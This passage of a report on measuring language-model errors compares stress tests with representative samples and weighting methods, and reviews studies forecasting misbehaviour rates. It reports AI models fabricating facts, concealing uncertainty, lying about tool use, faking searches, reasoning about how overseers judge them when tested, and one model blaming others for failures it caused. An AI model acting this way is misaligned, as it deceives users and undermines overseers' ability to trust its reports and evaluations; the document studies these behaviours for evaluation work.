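An evaluator may still need both a stress test and a representative sample when the two rank models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge found a problem in their replies to WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with one based on published scores from Petri, a tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common failures, such as hallucination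 and poor handling of uncertainty. If so, the agreement is little evidence of how models compare on the rare failures that Petri was designed to find. An evaluator who runs a stress test for rare failures should therefore report each kind of failure separately.

### Keeping the two sets separate

The simplest design is to keep the two sets apart and draw a separate conclusion from each. Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 factual questions at random from October's logs and finds errors in 2.4% of the replies. The evaluator can report that figure as the error rate for factual questions in those logs, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. Suppose lawyers also write 500 questions about minor court cases, and the model gets 200 of them wrong. The evaluator can report that the model often gets minor cases wrong, but not that users get wrong answers to 40% of their legal questions.

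Evaluators should run both sets with the same model settings and, as far as possible, the same grader. Otherwise the results can differ for reasons unrelated to the questions, such as the different browsing settings in the GPT-5 card.

This design is most informative when a new model's results change differently on the two sets of questions. If the model makes fewer errors on the stress test but not on the sample, the improvement may affect too few users to show up in the sample. If it makes fewer errors only on the sample, it has improved on ordinary questions but still has the known weakness. If it gives fewer correct answers on the sample and makes fewer errors on the stress test, the evaluator should check abstentions first, because the model may be declining more questions of every kind.

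The stress test can also show which questions to look for in the logs. If the model often invents details about minor court cases, the evaluator can train a classifier to find questions about these cases, estimate how common the questions are in traffic, and draw a random sample of them. The evaluator can then use this sample, rather than the stress test, to get an error rate for users.

### Oversampling the hard questions

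In the second design, the evaluator divides the population into groups called strata, draws extra questions from the hard strata, and weights the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its share of the population. All the questions come from the population, so the weighted result can describe it.

Suppose that a company's logs contain 1,000,000 factual questions, and that 1% of them are hard. The model gets 2% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Its true error rate is

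$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 2.4\%$$

The evaluator can grade 2,000 replies. A simple random sample of that size would contain only about 20 hard questions, so the estimated error rate on hard questions would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The evaluator could not tell whether the model gets 20% or 60% of them wrong.

Now suppose that the evaluator draws 1,000 questions from each stratum. The model gets about 20 easy questions and 400 hard ones wrong. Without weights, its error rate would appear to be 420 out of 2,000, or 21%, nearly nine times the true rate. To correct this, the evaluator calculates the error rate in each stratum and weights it by that stratum's share of the population:

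$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here *W_h* is the stratum's share of the population, *p_h* is its error rate, *n_h* is the number of questions drawn from it, and a hat marks an estimate. The weighted estimate is again 2.4%. The standard error in the hard stratum falls from about 11 points to 1.5, but the overall standard error rises from 0.34 to 0.44 because the evaluator drew fewer easy questions.

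Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It samples each stratum in proportion to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a right-or-wrong outcome, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.14 for the easy questions and 0.49 for the hard ones. Multiplying by each stratum's share gives 0.1386 and 0.0049, so the hard stratum should get 3.4% of the sample, or about 70 questions.

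| Sample | Easy questions | Hard questions | Standard error, hard stratum | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 1,980 | About 20 | 11 points | 0.34 points |
| Best for the overall rate | 1,932 | 68 | 5.9 points | 0.32 points |
| Compromise | 1,700 | 300 | 2.8 points | 0.34 points |
| Equal strata | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 0.44 points |

The hard stratum contributes only 0.4 of the 2.4 points, so measuring it very precisely barely improves the estimate of the overall rate. The two aims therefore conflict, but only mildly over a wide range. For example, a sample with 300 hard questions estimates the overall rate as precisely as simple random sampling does, and it cuts the standard error in the hard stratum by about three quarters.

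The evaluator has to assign questions to strata before drawing the sample, using features such as the topic or the obscurity of the subject. A classifier will usually do this, and it will make mistakes. If it recognises only half of the hard questions, the rest stay in the easy stratum and raise the error rate there to about 2.2%. The overall estimate is still right on average, because each stratum is weighted by the share of questions the classifier assigned to it. But the 40% error rate applies only to the hard questions that the classifier recognised, and the ones it missed may have a different error rate.

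Using the wrong population share causes a larger error. If hard questions make up 1% of current traffic but the evaluator uses an old figure of 2%, the estimate rises to 2.8%. To avoid this, the evaluator should run the classifier on the same logs the sample comes from.

### Giving each question its own chance of selection

Stratified weighting is a special case of inverse-probability weighting, which allows every question to have a different chance of selection. The evaluator divides each outcome by the question's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the test set:

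$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

In this formula, *N* is the size of the population, *e_i* is 1 if the answer to question *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *π_i* is the question's inclusion probability. With 1,000 questions drawn from each stratum, every easy question had a 1 in 990 chance of selection and every hard one a 1 in 10 chance, so each sampled easy question represents 990 questions and each sampled hard one represents 10. The estimated number of errors is 20 × 990 + 400 × 10 = 23,800 out of 1,000,000, or 2.4%. The same weights can correct measured calibration.

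In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use this idea to spend a small labelling budget on items where errors are likely. They train a second model, a surrogate, to predict how badly the tested model will do on each item. They then pick items at random, giving those with larger predicted errors a higher chance, and obtain the correct labels. They weight the results to remove the bias this selection creates, because an unweighted average would overstate the model's error.

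In theory, the best method is to pick items with probability proportional to their actual errors. Dividing any item's error by its selection probability would then give the same number, so one item would be enough to calculate the exact average. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the errors in advance, but sampling with a good surrogate comes closer to it than uniform sampling does.

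In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on two simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The savings may differ for language models. When Kossen and colleagues used one network's own uncertainty as the surrogate for choosing items, the estimates were worse than with uniform sampling. Many of the largest errors come from confident mistakes, and selecting items by a model's own uncertainty makes those unlikely to be chosen.

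This is especially dangerous when testing whether a model knows what it doesn't know, because the evaluator needs to find confident mistakes. Those mistakes can also make the estimate unstable. In a population of 1,000,000 questions, a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection counts as 100,000 questions. If it is sampled and the model gets it wrong, that one error adds ten percentage points to the estimate. Kossen and colleagues limit the problem by setting a minimum selection probability for every question.

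### Combining human labels with an automatic grader

A related method saves human labour after the evaluator has drawn the questions. An automatic grader can mark every reply cheaply but makes mistakes, while people are more reliable but can mark only a few. Prediction-powered inference uses the people's marks to estimate the grader's bias and subtracts it:

$$\hat p = \text{grader's rate on all replies} + (\text{people's rate} - \text{grader's rate})_{\text{on the replies people checked}}$$

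Suppose a grader rejects 4.0% of 100,000 answers. People check a random 1,000 of them and reject 5.1%, while the grader rejects 4.2% of the same 1,000. The grader's rate on this sample is 0.9 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 4.9%. This is likely to be closer to the truth than the people's 5.1%, because the grader rejected a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers happened to be slightly worse than average. If the grader is unreliable, the evaluator can give it less weight in the formula, or none.

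One correction may not suit every kind of question. An automatic grader may judge answers to "What is the capital of France?" accurately but answers to "What is the best way to cook a hamburger?" less accurately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes a separate correction in each stratum and weights the results by population share. In tests on real data, the researchers formed the strata from the grader's scores. With this method, 300 human ratings of document summaries gave about the same precision as 600 without the grader. On a question-answering set, the method made confidence intervals up to about 30% narrower than human ratings alone, compared with about 20% for the unstratified version.

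Fisch and colleagues note that the evaluator must be able to choose how many items to draw from each stratum, so the method doesn't directly apply to human ratings that someone has already collected. Its guarantees hold only for large samples, and the strata help only if they separate items that differ.

Most of the benefit may come from the strata rather than the correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested both on three sets of human preferences between replies and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted replies into ten strata by automatic score, drew from each in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels using population weights. Without the strata, the mean squared error (the average squared distance between estimate and truth) was nearly three times as large for one question-answering system. After stratification,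 even the best fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

Liu and colleagues also tried taking more labels from strata where the scores suggested greater uncertainty. Across the 19 systems, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The largest increase was for a system whose highest-scoring answers had scores near 1, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the grader's high scores were often wrong and five labels were too few.

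An evaluator could avoid this by taking a small pilot sample to see where human labels vary. Using a pilot worked better for 17 of the 19 systems, but when Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with a sample that draws from each score stratum in proportion to its size. An evaluator who also wants a precise result for hard questions can add more of them, but should keep a reasonable number of questions in every stratum that looks easy.

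Too many strata can also make the estimate worse. With 100 labels, dividing each of four task types into ten score groups produced 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Using five score groups per task type gave a better estimate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Even a stratified sample may contain no examples of a very rare failure. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from a smaller set of questions. They estimate the probability that each question will cause a failure, rather than just recording whether it did so once. They do this either by asking the question many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

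A larger set of questions will usually include some that are more likely to cause a failure, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability rises fairly regularly with the size of the set. If *Q*(*n*) is the failure probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in *n*.

| Questions (*n*) | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Failure probability of the worst question |
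|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |

In this invented example, the evaluator has measured the first two rows. The value of −ln *Q*(*n*) falls by a quarter between them, and the evaluator calculated the last two rows by assuming that it keeps falling at this rate. Jones and colleagues fit their trend to the ten most dangerous questions in the test set.

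They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but not to publish as an error rate. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the forecast could change depending on which questions happened to enter the test set. The same accuracy may not hold for false answers to factual questions, which they didn't test.

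The forecast also assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. Questions written because models fail them would break that assumption, so an evaluator has to start from a random sample here too.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure rare failures on a single question. They alter a model's internals to make bad replies more common, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary repeated sampling to produce matching estimates, including estimates of hallucination rates.

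### Why hand-written questions cannot be reweighted

All of these weighting methods need a known chance of selection, π*_i*, for each question. Hand-written questions don't have one because their writer did not draw them from the target population. Users ask many questions that the writer had no chance of thinking of, and they may never ask some of the questions the writer included.

Weighting the written questions by topic to match real traffic corrects the mix of topics but not the choice of questions within them. Suppose that in every topic a model gets 2% of users' questions wrong but 40% of the written ones, because the writers looked for hard cases. However the evaluator weights the topics, the weighted error rate will be 40%. Reweighting the HateCheck scores likewise corrects the proportion of hateful cases, but the harmless cases are still much harder than ordinary posts.

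Saving the rejected questions helps a little. If SimpleQA had saved every question its trainers wrote, it could have estimated a model's error rate on the whole pool. But that pool still wouldn't represent what people ask, because it would contain only questions the trainers thought of.

Real questions can have unknown inclusion probabilities too. ChatGPT conversations that users flag for errors come from real traffic, but the chance that a user flags an error is unknown. An evaluator could estimate that chance by taking a random sample of conversations, finding the errors and counting how many the users had flagged. But the random sample would already provide the error rate, so the evaluator would have little reason to reweight the flagged conversations.

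### What to disclose

A report that combines the two kinds of question should let readers see how each one entered the test and what claim it supports.

| | Representative sample | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Product, dates, languages and all exclusions | Who wrote or collected the questions, and which weakness they target |
| Selection | Sampling method, strata and inclusion probabilities | Any models used as filters, and how many questions they removed |
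| Result | Weighted rate with its uncertainty, and raw counts for each stratum | Raw counts for each type of question |
| Claim | How often the failure occurs in the stated population | That the failure can occur, and on what kind of question |

For both sets, the report should also give the model version, its settings, the number of abstentions and the grader's measured error rate. It should specify whether each rate is per question, per claim or per reply.

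Williams and colleagues set a good example of how to report exclusions. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees, business customers, API and coding traffic, and conversations with attached files. They say their results best describe the traffic that remained. They also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

They were also open about changes to the analysis. They registered their predictions in March 2026, revised them in April after improving their method, and published the results for both versions. After seeing the outcomes, they found that they had entered an earlier model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better. They reported both the mistake, which readers could not have discovered from the final figures alone, and the corrected result.

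The evaluator should report the standard error of a weighted result as well as the number of questions, because the number alone doesn't show how precise the result is. In the worked example, 2,000 questions split equally between easy and hard measure the overall error rate about as precisely as 1,200 random ones would.

A company usually can't publish its users' conversations for privacy reasons, but it can publish the number of questions and errors in each stratum. Readers can then estimate the error rate on their own questions. If 5% of another company's questions are hard, and its easy and hard questions resemble those in the sample, it can expect an error rate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%, instead of 2.4%.

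## Checking which kind of test predicts performance in use

To check whether a test predicts performance in use, a developer can use the test results to forecast the model's errors before release, and record the forecast without revising it later. After release, the developer runs the same grader on a random sample of real replies and compares the results with the forecast. The grader needs to be the same because a stricter one, for example, would find more errors even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

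### Rankings, directions and rates

A developer might want to forecast which of several models will make the fewest errors, whether a new model will make more or fewer errors than the one it replaces, or how often a model will make errors. A test can predict one of these well and another badly. Suppose a company releases four models in turn and gets these error rates.

| Model | Stress test | Representative sample | In use after release |
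|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| B | 50% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| C | 44% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| D | 46% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The stress test ranks the models correctly and gets the direction of every change right, but its rates are about eight times too high. The sample's rates are all within a factor of 1.3 of the true rates, but they make D look slightly better than C when D is slightly worse. Someone choosing between C and D would therefore do better with the stress test, while a hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers its staff will see needs the sample.

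Data from past releases can be used to estimate a new model's failure rate in use from its stress-test score. For models A to C, the stress-test rate was on average 8.2 times the rate in use, so D's 46% suggests about 5.6% in use. That is closer to the true rate than the sample's 4.3%. But the method works only if the ratio stays roughly constant from model to model. If the company had picked the questions because A failed them, that selection alone would make A do worse on them than its successors, regardless of how the models performed in use.

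A forecast should also be compared with the simple assumption that the new model will have the same error rate as the old one. If error rates hardly change between releases, that assumption will usually be close, and a test that predicts no better adds nothing.

### How OpenAI checked its forecasts

Williams and colleagues ran this kind of check on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took random ChatGPT conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply, a method they call deployment simulation. A grading model with fixed instructions checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release it checked the new model's real replies for the same 20. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the team had three model changes to forecast.

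Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team finalized them after the release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models are weaker evidence because the team made them when the real rates were already available.

Eleven of the categories cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

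Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other ways of forecasting. The first assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The second used Challenging Prompts, a stress test that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The test uses real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it measures the percentage of unsafe replies. To forecast the rate in real use from that percentage, they plotted one against the other for the three earlier models, on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line to the three points. They fitted a separate line for each category. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the 20 categories, all nine of which are types of forbidden content.

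### Which way the rates moved

Both methods forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in nine categories across three changes of model, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

Three of the stress test's six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test showed no change at any release, which Williams and colleagues count as a wrong forecast. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the stress test in seven. The real rates for extremism were also tiny, with GPT-5.1's at two in 100,000 replies.

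A developer cannot pick out these 13 cases in advance, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. It is more practical to check how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. By the paper's rounded figures, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in six of the same 12. The simulation's advantage therefore does not come only from how the researchers chose the cases.

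Neither method predicted small changes well. In the 14 cases where the real rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, which is about chance. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method got seven of nine directions right. The simulation did better only on the four large changes, where it got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

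Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than forecasting the rate itself, because some errors cancel when two simulated rates are compared. The paper's forecasts of direction use this comparison, with one simulated rate for each model. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, simulated harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The forecast was right about the increase, although the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the real rate.

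### How close the rates came

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so anyone who knew roughly which kinds of misbehaviour were common would also have got a high correlation.

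The simulation showed no overall gain in a more demanding comparison, against the previous model's rates. Its GPT-5.4 forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which penalises large misses heavily, was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three (*p* = 0.66).

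Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and that these changes matter most for a decision to release. But choosing these categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in every one of them. In the other nine categories, the simulation was more accurate in only three.

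The simulation forecast real rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The team says this result should not count as confirmation, because it corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The largest proportional error from Challenging Prompts was for extremism, with a forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 4.6. The simulation forecast 1.3. Challenging Prompts also underestimated help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to those prompts, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation forecast 12.0.

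The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate, so any gap must come from differences between the test environment and ChatGPT. They then repeated the test with older conversations from GPT-5.2 to see how much the change in users' messages added to the gap.

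The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. It has since corrected this.

Tools are harder to imitate, because web pages and files change. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had one model make up the results of another model's tool calls. They asked a third model to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the model simulating the tools was also given the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool calls, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

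The bank Nubank had similar trouble when it simulated conversations with its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), most of the engineering effort went into matching the simulation to the bank's real systems. Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and has caught broken tool calls that way, but it still bases deployment decisions on live tests with customers. A factual test with web search may also fail to match real use, because the model may find different pages for users a month later.

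Real use also varies over time. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the weekly rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Even so, a forecast can look good or bad depending on which two weeks the developer checks it against. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

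A random sample can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search through simulated replies would have caught it before release. But this is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. A random sample would still miss the rarest failures.

### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

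These are the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the two categories closest to factual knowledge, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339 | 247 | 244 |

In both categories, the previous model's rate was a better forecast than the simulation. The simulation underestimated the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, while the previous model's rate was off by a factor of 1.2. For concealed uncertainty, the rate barely changed between models, and the simulation overestimated it by a factor of 1.4.

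Fabricated facts also hurt the simulation's overall score more than any other category. Without that category, the simulation predicts better on average than the previous model's rates do. The simulation did best on a related category, lying about tools, which includes inventing results and attributing them to a tool. That rate rose from 65 to 207 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation had forecast 198. The method seems able to detect a big change in this kind of dishonesty, but it added nothing when the rate barely changed.

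These categories do not measure ordinary factual errors. The grader counts a fact as fabricated only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. Giving the wrong year for a battle doesn't count if the model's reasoning didn't indicate that the year was wrong. This helps explain why the rate is only 0.3% of replies, when OpenAI had found major factual errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies to ChatGPT prompts. Concealed uncertainty means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. That is closer to overconfidence, but the grader doesn't compare stated confidence with how often the model is right.

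There was also no Challenging Prompts forecast for either category. The 92% against 54% result therefore comes entirely from forbidden content, where the main issue is what a model is willing to write. It provides no direct evidence on whether SimpleQA or a sample of users' questions better predicts factual errors. The finding about the environment seems most likely to apply to factual errors, since factual accuracy depends heavily on search and on how long the model reasons.

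### Public conversations as a substitute

Few people outside OpenAI can repeat this study, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll tried replacing them with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. They asked five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, to write new final replies, then compared the results with the models' real rates in ChatGPT.

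WildChat was a rough but useful guide. For the three latest models, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be correct in half. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, the average rank correlation with the ranking in real use was 0.57. Single forecasts could still be far off, and a margin wide enough to cover 95% of them would be a factor of 11 in either direction.

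WildChat did worst on six categories of misconduct that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The six include fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others, probably because of a few extreme misses, since the average error across all categories was only a factor of 3.6.

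Companies usually don't show outsiders a model's full reasoning. When the grader could not see it, the average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside evaluator checking whether a model hides its doubts would therefore need to be especially cautious about a WildChat result. WildChat may well do better for ordinary factual errors, since an evaluator can check a claim against a source without seeing the model's reasoning, but neither study tested this.

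### A stress test that gave the same ranking

One of Sheahan and Carroll's results suggests that artificial stress tests can help predict ordinary behaviour. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was given no list of what to look for, then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's stress test for serious misbehaviour.

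Petri's conversations are artificial and run over many turns, while most of WildChat's are short everyday chats. Yet the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is correct. The first is that models differ in how safe they are in general, so a model that behaves well in everyday chats also behaves well under pressure. If this is right, a sample of ordinary conversations could help rank models even on dangerous behaviour that never appears in the sample. The second is that common faults such as hallucination may largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case the score is at least a decent guide to everyday quality.

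Under either one, a stress test ranked models almost the same way as a sample of real but dated conversations did. This counts against the idea that only representative questions can rank models. The result does not extend to rates, because Petri's scores do not estimate how often anything happens.

The result has some weak points. The researchers took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Scores on both tests also followed a similar trend over time, so the agreement might partly reflect the models' ages. Nobody compared either ranking with real use for the other companies' models.

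Other research makes a common factor plausible. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. For 27 newer models, it used only five of each model's scores and data from before that model's release to predict the remaining scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. Models that do well on a few benchmarks evidently tend to do well on others, so a benchmark can predict performance in use without measuring the skill it is named for.

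*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) shows how to check for this. It examined whether common-sense tests predict how well models handle related tasks, such as understanding what a speaker implies, after accounting for model size and scores on unrelated benchmarks. How well the tests predicted this varied. Reworked versions ranked the models much as the originals had and predicted little better. An evaluator could similarly check whether SimpleQA predicts factual errors in use any better than a maths benchmark does.

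### When a model recognises a test

A test can also predict badly because the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. If that were the main problem, developers could keep their hard questions and disguise them better.

To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It recognised most of the traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misjudged, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

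A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while answering, so the team searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it did. The reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time in tests designed to reveal scheming and 0.018% of the time in real use. Reasoning about how overseers would judge it, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% to 76% of responses on the two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of responses in real use.

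The effect was much smaller on question-and-answer tests. The detector recognised 98.9% of the transcripts from OpenAI-Proof QA, a private set, but metagaming appeared in only 0.84% of them and seemed to have almost no influence on the answers. Suspecting a test can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, but it might make the model guess more readily if training has taught it that exams rarely reward "I don't know". An evaluator worried about recognition in a factual test should therefore check the abstention rate first.

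Recognition is also unlikely to explain the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts, because real users wrote those prompts. OpenAI's selection method is a more likely cause. To separate the two causes in a factual test, an evaluator could ask for the same facts twice, once as quiz questions and once in messages worded like those in the logs. If the model's answers differ, the format matters. If they are the same but much worse than on a representative sample, the choice of facts is responsible.

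A model may also recognise the question itself from its training text. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics when the researchers reworded the benchmark questions. Users don't word their questions like benchmark questions, so a score that depends on familiar wording will overstate how well the model performs in use.

### Benchmarks and users' preferences

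Before developers published forecasts of this kind, researchers often checked their benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer. MixEval (2024) was designed to match these votes more closely without collecting new ones. It paired questions people had asked on the web with similar questions from existing benchmarks, which already had answers.

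Later results were mixed. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as office assistants, but its ranking of models was closer to those of two exam-style benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (rank correlations above 0.9), than to the ranking by users on Chatbot Arena (0.74). *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models that did better on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses people's preferences to learn how much weight to give each benchmark question, so that the resulting ranking matches their choices.

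This could help a company predict which model its users will like. It is less useful for predicting errors, because someone who asks a question without knowing the answer may vote for a false answer that sounds confident.

### Factual benchmarks and results in the field

Studies that directly compare a factual benchmark with error rates in use seem to be rare. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card came close by reporting results on both SimpleQA and ChatGPT prompts. But the card came out with the model, so it could not include the error rate in live use needed to judge which set was the better predictor.

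Most of the other evidence is indirect. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* cites a 2025 study in which models' scores on the medical exam set MedQA correlated only weakly with their clinical performance.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared models' predictions of how much money ventures would raise with the amounts they raised. Of the three benchmarks it checked, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, was significantly associated with better predictions. When a model's score on that benchmark was one standard deviation higher, the correlation between its predictions and the results was about 0.15 higher. MMLU-Pro, which the study treats as a measure of broad factual knowledge, showed no significant association.

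This is a point in favour of hard questions, since Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer. But judging ventures is very different from recalling facts. Scores on the three benchmarks probably also rise and fall together, so it is difficult to tell which one matters.

### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own work. For an October 2026 report, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Astra scored 166 and Fable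 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

An index of this kind can rank models without showing whether any of them is good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer versions and four other models on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top the index.

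An overall index can hide differences that matter for a particular job. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needs judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. Short factual questions would be unlikely to reveal that a model can overlook its own role in a failure.

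Epoch's tasks are more realistic than those in most benchmarks, but they are not a random sample of its work. The group removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing tasks that a model already does well lowers the average score, just as filtering out easy questions does, so 65% probably understates how well the models would do across all of Epoch's work. There are also only 11 tasks, so if each counts equally, a 60-point difference on one task moves the gap between two models' averages by more than five points.
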